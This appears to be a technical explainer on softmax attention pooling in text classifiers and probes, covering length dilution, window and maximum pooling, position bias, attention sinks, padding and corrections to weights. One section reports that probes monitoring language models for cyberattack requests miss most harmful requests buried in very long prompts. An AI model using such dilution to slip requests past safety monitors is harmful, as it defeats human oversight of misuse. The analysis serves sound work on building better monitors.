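Averages over texts also mix short texts with long ones. The mean weight in a text of T tokens is always 1/T, whatever the gate has learned, so a gate that weights all tokens equally gives each one 0.05 in a 20-token text and 0.002 in a 500-token text. A weight of 0.02 is below this uniform baseline in the first text and ten times the baseline in the second. A gate can also give more weight to the start or end of a text, whatever words are there.

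### How a token loses weight in a longer text

Suppose a token's score is m above the scores of the other T − 1 tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is

$$a = \frac{1}{1+(T-1)\,e^{-m}}$$

If all the other tokens in a text of T tokens have the same score, one token must score ln(T − 1) higher than they do to hold half the softmax weight. This margin rises by about 2.3 each time the text becomes ten times as long.

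| Tokens in the text | Weight with a margin of 5 | Margin needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 |

This fall is dilution, since the token's own score stays the same. The ratios between weights also stay the same, because $a_t/a_u = \exp(s_t - s_u)$. At all four lengths, the leading token has 148 times the weight of each of the other tokens. Dilution therefore doesn't change the ranking of the words in a heatmap.

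But it can change the label. If the leading token has a value of 4 and all the others −1, the output is 5a − 1, where a is the leading token's weight. This is 3.7 for 10 tokens, 2.0 for 100 and −0.35 for 1,000, and the label changes once the text reaches 595 tokens. The weights reflect this correctly, but many displays would hide it. If the software scales the colours so that the largest weight is always the darkest, the leading token looks equally dark in short and long texts.

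Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, proved a version of this law for unequal scores, in which an average over the other tokens replaces $e^{-m}$. They trained small attention heads to copy the second-to-last token in texts of 8 to 16 tokens, then tested them on texts of up to 48. On their fitted curve, the weight on the correct token is about 0.94 for 12 tokens and 0.54 for 48. Accuracy fell less, from 100% to 83%, because a token can determine the answer with much less than all the weight.

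The effect is strongest before training. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (Richter and Wattenhofer, 2020) points out that attention scores normally start near zero, so softmax pooling starts out close to a plain average. The standard deviation of an average of T independent values is 1/√T of a single value's, which is 22% for 20 tokens and 4.5% for 500. An untrained classifier's outputs therefore vary less across long texts than across short ones. This applies to EleutherAI's attention probes, whose queries start at exactly zero.

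One remedy is to multiply the scores by the logarithm of the text's length. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among earlier proposals, along with adjusting the softmax's temperature, a number that divides every score. If the multiplier is ln T / ln 100, which leaves 100-token texts unchanged, the weights in the table become 0.58, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.69. But the multiplier also enlarges the margins of irrelevant tokens that happen to score highly. It changes the classifier's output too, so a developer can't apply it only to the heatmap.

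Zsámboki and colleagues instead rescale the attention output to a standard size, which restores a signal that averaging has shrunk. In a pooled classifier, this would add a non-linear step after pooling, so the tokens' contributions would no longer add up to the output.

### Attacks missed in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts far longer than those in training. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and most were trained on attack prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, the researchers surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attack prompts were built similarly, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

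| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention in 10-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum pooling | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum pooling, 20 gates | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |

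The ordinary attention probe missed only 9.98% of short attacks. On long prompts, Kramár and colleagues' table shows many misses and no false alarms, although they write that softmax weighting causes "overtriggering" there, which would mean false alarms. Dilution would produce misses. In a 900,000-token prompt, 50 request tokens that each score 5 above the surrounding code together hold 0.8% of the weight. They would need to score 9.8 above it to hold half.

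These error rates don't prove that dilution caused every miss. The language model's activations may also change in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also chose the alarm threshold on short prompts and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, so long attack prompts could score higher than long harmless ones and still fall below the threshold. In that case, a separate threshold for long prompts would catch some of these attacks.

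Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate to 1.34%, so a softmax probe can learn to handle them. It also cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The comparison may not be exact, since this probe was evaluated separately, apparently on a different set of test prompts. Every other miss rate for long attacks corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 231 (the ordinary attention probe missed 203), but 1.34% does not.

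### Maximum and window pooling

Maximum pooling avoids dilution by dropping the weighted average. For each gate, the probe takes the largest value anywhere in the text, then adds these maxima together. Appending harmless text can't lower a maximum, so if the probe flags a request in a short prompt, it still flags that request when thousands of lines of code follow.

The disadvantage is that each extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a value high enough to trigger the alarm. A 1,000-token text then triggers it 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token text 59% of the time. Using more gates adds further chances, which fits the jump in false alarms to 82.14% with 20 gates. A probe of this kind has no gate weights, but a developer can show which token produced each gate's maximum.

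Window pooling is a compromise. Kramár and colleagues compute a weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and take the largest of these averages. For one gate, the average for the window ending at position t is

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j} = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{s_j}}$$

Dividing a token's weight by the total weight in its window cancels out the softmax's denominator for the whole text. A token that scores 5 above its neighbours therefore has 0.94 of the weight in its window, however long the text is.

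Differences in gate scores between distant parts of the text also cancel out. A window in which every score is −5 counts as much as one in which every score is +5, so a passage with low scores can still determine the output if its values are high. A heatmap of softmax weights over the whole text would leave that passage almost uncoloured. For such a probe, a developer should display the weights within the winning window, normalised to sum to 1.

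*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both softmax and maximum pooling rely too much on a few high-scoring tokens, which causes false alarms when technical terms appear in harmless conversations. Their probe averages the token outputs over each window of 16 consecutive tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores. They intend this to require evidence from several places in the text.

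But the windows overlap, so one token belongs to up to 16 of them. If a single token's output rises by 32, the average of each window containing it rises by 2, and those windows could fill all eight places. He and colleagues also add a training penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations, which discourages such spikes. A display of the eight windows should still show how far they overlap, because all eight may depend on the same token.

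### Biases towards one end of the text

EleutherAI's learned position bias adds p times a token's position to its gate score. If p = 0.01, the last token of a 100-token text gets 2.7 times the weight of the first when their scores are otherwise equal. In a 1,000-token text, it gets about 22,000 times the weight. So a bias that hardly matters in short training texts can dominate the weights in a long one.

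If all tokens have the same content score, about half of the weight in the 1,000-token text falls on the last 69 tokens. The last token has a weight of about 0.01, and making the text longer barely changes it. The bias limits dilution near the end, but only by removing almost all the weight from the beginning. The first token's content score has to be 10 higher than the last token's for the two to have equal weight.

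As p grows without limit, all the weight moves to the last token, so a probe that reads only the last token is a special case of an attention probe. EleutherAI found that last-token probes generally did better than plain averages on one of its two dataset collections. On that collection, eight-gate attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, although they could have learned to imitate them. A learned bias is therefore not necessarily the best one for the task.

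A developer can subtract p times the index from each score and display the rest, but what remains may still depend partly on position. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, separated the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into terms that depend on the tokens, on their positions, or on both. The position terms gave higher scores to nearby tokens, whatever the words were. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector at the input, and a probe's gate could learn to use any trace of that position vector in the activations.

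How the encoder represents position also affects the weights in longer texts. Singh and colleagues trained some of their attention heads with learned position vectors like GPT-2's. On inputs longer than those used in training, accuracy fell to about 7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing. The vectors for the new positions were untrained, and the heads still gave more weight to a fixed position from the training range. In such a network, a heatmap of a long text could highlight a word only because it stands where the relevant word stood in training.

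Heads that used rotary encoding, which makes scores depend on the distance between tokens, still favoured the correct position in every run and at every length. Heads with a simple distance penalty reached about 97% accuracy when the target was next to the last token, but only 11% to 13% when it was one place further back. A penalty that grows steadily with distance can favour one end of a text, but it can't pick out the second-nearest token. The same is true of a linear bias in a probe, unless the activations supply more information about position.

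### Attention sinks and later tokens

An attention sink receives a large weight whatever the text contains. Kamoda and colleagues trace GPT-2's sink at the first token to that position's vector, whose entries vary far more than those at other positions. The normalisation step before the attention layer then raises the first token's score. They cite Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the first token's value vector in GPT-2-medium, a larger version of the model, is 19.4 times shorter than average. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's separators also combine large weights with short vectors.

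These sinks are inside the language model, but a probe's gate can create one too. Many language models begin every text with the same start marker. In a model that reads left to right, nothing comes before the marker, so its activation and value are the same for every text. Weight on the marker moves the output towards that constant value, which is useful when the gate detects nothing relevant.

Suppose the marker has a score of 8 and a value of 0, and every other token scores 0. The marker's weight is 0.97 in a 100-token text, 0.75 in a 1,000-token text and 0.23 in a 10,000-token text. The output therefore rises from 3% to 25% and then 77% of the other tokens' average value. If that average is positive, this dilution can make a softmax probe raise a false alarm on a harmless text merely because the text is long, although Kramár and colleagues' attention probe produced no false alarms on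 long prompts.

Leaving the marker out of the heatmap also inflates the other weights if they are rescaled to sum to 1. If the marker has a weight of 0.90 and "good" has 0.06, rescaling raises "good" to 0.60. It is safer to keep the marker in the display and show its value beside it.

A gate may also favour late tokens because, in a model that reads left to right, only the last activation can contain information about the whole text. The full stop in the earlier example, whose activation contained information about its sentence, illustrates this. If a heatmap shows most of the weight on the final full stop, the cause could be this effect, a learned position bias or both. Removing the bias term from the scores shows how much of the weight comes from the bias.

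### Padding and truncation

Software usually processes texts in batches and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens so that all are the same length. A correct implementation gives padding a weight of zero. If this step is missing, the words receive less weight. For example, adding 12 padding tokens with scores and values of zero to "not a good film" lowers gate A's weight on "not" from 0.61 to 0.31 and halves the gate's output, from −1.38 to −0.69. The weight and the output would then depend on the length of the longest text in the batch.

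Padding at the start of a text also moves every word to a later index. With a linear position bias, this doesn't change the words' weights if the padding has no weight, because the shift adds the same amount to every real word's score. It could change them in an encoder with learned position vectors, unless the software numbers positions from the first real word.

Many encoders accept only a fixed number of tokens, often 512, and the software discards the rest. This truncation is harder to notice because the weights on the remaining tokens still sum to 1, so the heatmap looks complete. If a review ends with its verdict after token 512, the classifier never receives it, and the heatmap cannot show that it is missing. The display should mark where the text was cut and give the number of missing tokens.

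### When length predicts the label

A classifier can also use length as evidence. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) studied this in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* after encountering it in their work on insurance claims, where the files for very costly claims differ in length from those for ordinary claims. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer encoder, on Yelp reviews after removing most of the short negative reviews and most of the long positive ones.

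The table shows accuracy on the full test set, on test reviews with the same link between length and label, and on those with the opposite link. The last column shows accuracy on the full test set after Baillargeon and Lamontagne removed every training review whose length fell outside the range that both labels shared.

| Overlap in length between labels | Full test set | Same link | Opposite link | Full test set after removal |
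|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98% | 98% | 97% | – |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% | 98% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% | 98% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% | not possible |

When positive and negative training reviews did not overlap in length, the classifier ignored what the reviews said and labelled every long one negative and every short one positive. Three other encoders did almost the same. A developer who tested only on data with the same link between length and label would have seen perfect accuracy.

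Removing texts of extreme length worked well even when the two classes' lengths overlapped by only 25%, but it requires some overlap. It also equalizes only the range of lengths. If most texts near the top of the shared range still belong to one class, length still helps predict the class, and a developer would have to match the two classes within narrow bands of length.

RoBERTa, like BERT, has no pooling gate, but one test of it is still relevant to probes. Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained only the final classification layer and got 98% accuracy when the test data had the same link between length and label as the training data, and 51% when the link was reversed. The encoder's vectors therefore already contained some information about length that a small classifier could use.

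A softmax gate can make a classifier's output depend on text length even if the vectors contain no information about length. In the dilution example, the leading token had a margin of 5 and a value of 4, and the other tokens had a value of −1. If the leading token is a start marker and the rest are arbitrary words, the classifier labels texts of up to 594 tokens positive and longer texts negative. The marker has the largest weight in both cases. A heatmap of the weights can't show that the label depends on the length of the text and not on any particular word.

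Developers can test whether a classifier responds to text length by adding neutral sentences to a text and checking whether the label changes. The label could also change because the added sentences take weight away from a relevant word. To separate the two explanations, developers can run the same test on texts made only of neutral sentences. If the output still moves steadily with length, the classifier is responding to length itself.

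### Correcting weights for length

The simplest correction is to multiply the weight by T, which gives 1 for a token at the uniform baseline. The logarithm of that product, the log ratio to uniform, is zero at the baseline. Its advantage is that equal differences in score give equal differences in the log ratio. For entropy, the usual correction is to divide by its maximum, ln T. The table applies these corrections to a token with a constant margin of 5.

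| Tokens | Weight | Weight × T | Log ratio to uniform | Log ratio to the other tokens | Entropy / ln T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 9.4 | 2.24 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 4.09 | 5.00 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 129 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 146 | 4.99 | 5.00 | 0.99 |

Weight times T still depends on length, because it can't exceed T. In a ten-token text, even a token with all the weight reaches only 10. The log ratio to uniform has the same limitation, since the token's own weight is part of the average it is compared with. Comparing it only with the average of the other tokens removes the problem:

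$$\ln\frac{a\,(T-1)}{1-a}$$

This recovers the margin of 5 at every length but does not remove the influence of the neighbouring words. Under gate A, for example, it gives "good" −0.14 in "not a good film" and 1.00 in "a good film", although "good" has the same score in both.

Dividing the entropy by ln T corrects only for the maximum possible entropy. Even with unchanged margins, the ratio rises from 0.15 to 0.99 as texts get longer, so a gate can look selective on short texts and nearly uniform on long ones. Some of the differences between datasets in EleutherAI's averaged entropies could therefore come from text length, and such averages are comparable only between texts of similar length.

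Raw gate scores avoid dilution, but they can be reliably compared only within a text. Adding the same constant to every score in a text leaves its weights unchanged, so training does not directly keep scores at the same level across texts. A score of 4 may be the highest in one text and below average in another.

None of these corrections shows whether a token affected the output, which also depends on its value.

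### When weights compare across texts

Multiplying the softmax formula by T gives

$$a_t\,T = \frac{e^{s_t}}{Z/T}, \qquad Z=\sum_u e^{s_u}$$

If Z/T, the average exponentiated score, is nearly the same in two texts, then equal scores give nearly equal corrected weights in both. How reliably corrected weights can be compared across texts therefore depends on how little this average varies between them.

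Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, separated the weights of attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small into a preference for certain positions and an adjustment for each token's content. The separation is approximate and typically misplaces about 5% of the weight. Gibson then studied six heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. Across 1,000 web texts, with "the" as the current token, the softmax denominators of these heads stayed fairly close to a common value after adjustment for position.

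Three of the six heads varied more because they emphasise stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". Program code, with its unusual mix of tokens, gave extreme values for two of them. Stability therefore depends on both the head and how similar the texts are in kind.

The average exponentiated score varies more between texts when the scores are more spread out. Suppose a gate has no position preference and the scores in a text are independent draws from a normal distribution. In 1,000-token texts, the average exponentiated score varies between texts by about 1.7% of its mean if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, by 23% if it is 2, and by 285% if it is 3. Tokens in real texts aren't independent, so the true variation may be larger.

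A position preference reduces the number of tokens that matter for this average. With a bias of 0.01 per token, the average over a long text is only about as stable as an average over 200 equally weighted tokens. Weights are therefore easier to compare across texts when the gate is broad and its preferences are weak, but the heatmaps that people find most striking come from gates that put most of their weight on a few words.

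Gibson's results concern attention inside a small language model, so a developer has to check each probe separately. The check takes little extra computation because the probe already computes Z. Plotting Z/T for a few hundred texts, coloured by length and kind, would show which groups are comparable.

### Separating position from content

A position-matched control compares a token's weight with the average weight at the same position in other texts of similar length. If the last token of a 100-token review has a weight of 0.08, and last tokens in reviews of about that length average 0.08, the weight gives little information about that particular token. Maiorca and colleagues made a similar correction in their comparison of language models.

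This control can also remove effects of content. Reviewers often put their verdict in the last sentence, so a gate that gives verdicts high weight also has a high average weight there. Subtracting that average would hide the gate's response to the words themselves. Estimating the average weight for a position also takes many texts, as it does for a word.

A developer can test the effect of position more directly by placing "The film is not good" at the start, middle and end of the same 500-token review and recording the sentence's total weight and contribution each time. The words and length stay the same, so they can't explain any difference.

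For a probe on a language model, it helps to run the test in two ways. First, the developer reorders the stored activations without rerunning the language model. If the probe uses ordinary softmax pooling with no position bias, its output cannot change, because a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so any change comes from the probe's position bias. Second, the developer runs the language model on the rearranged text, which adds the effect of position on the activations.

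Moving the sentence in the second version also changes the text before it and which later activations can carry information about it. Its meaning may change too, for instance if "the film" now comes before the film's title. Repeating the test with a neutral sentence of the same length gives a baseline for these side effects. Kramár and colleagues already placed harmful requests at three points in their long prompts, so reporting the miss rate and the request's total gate weight for each placement would be a small extension of their test.
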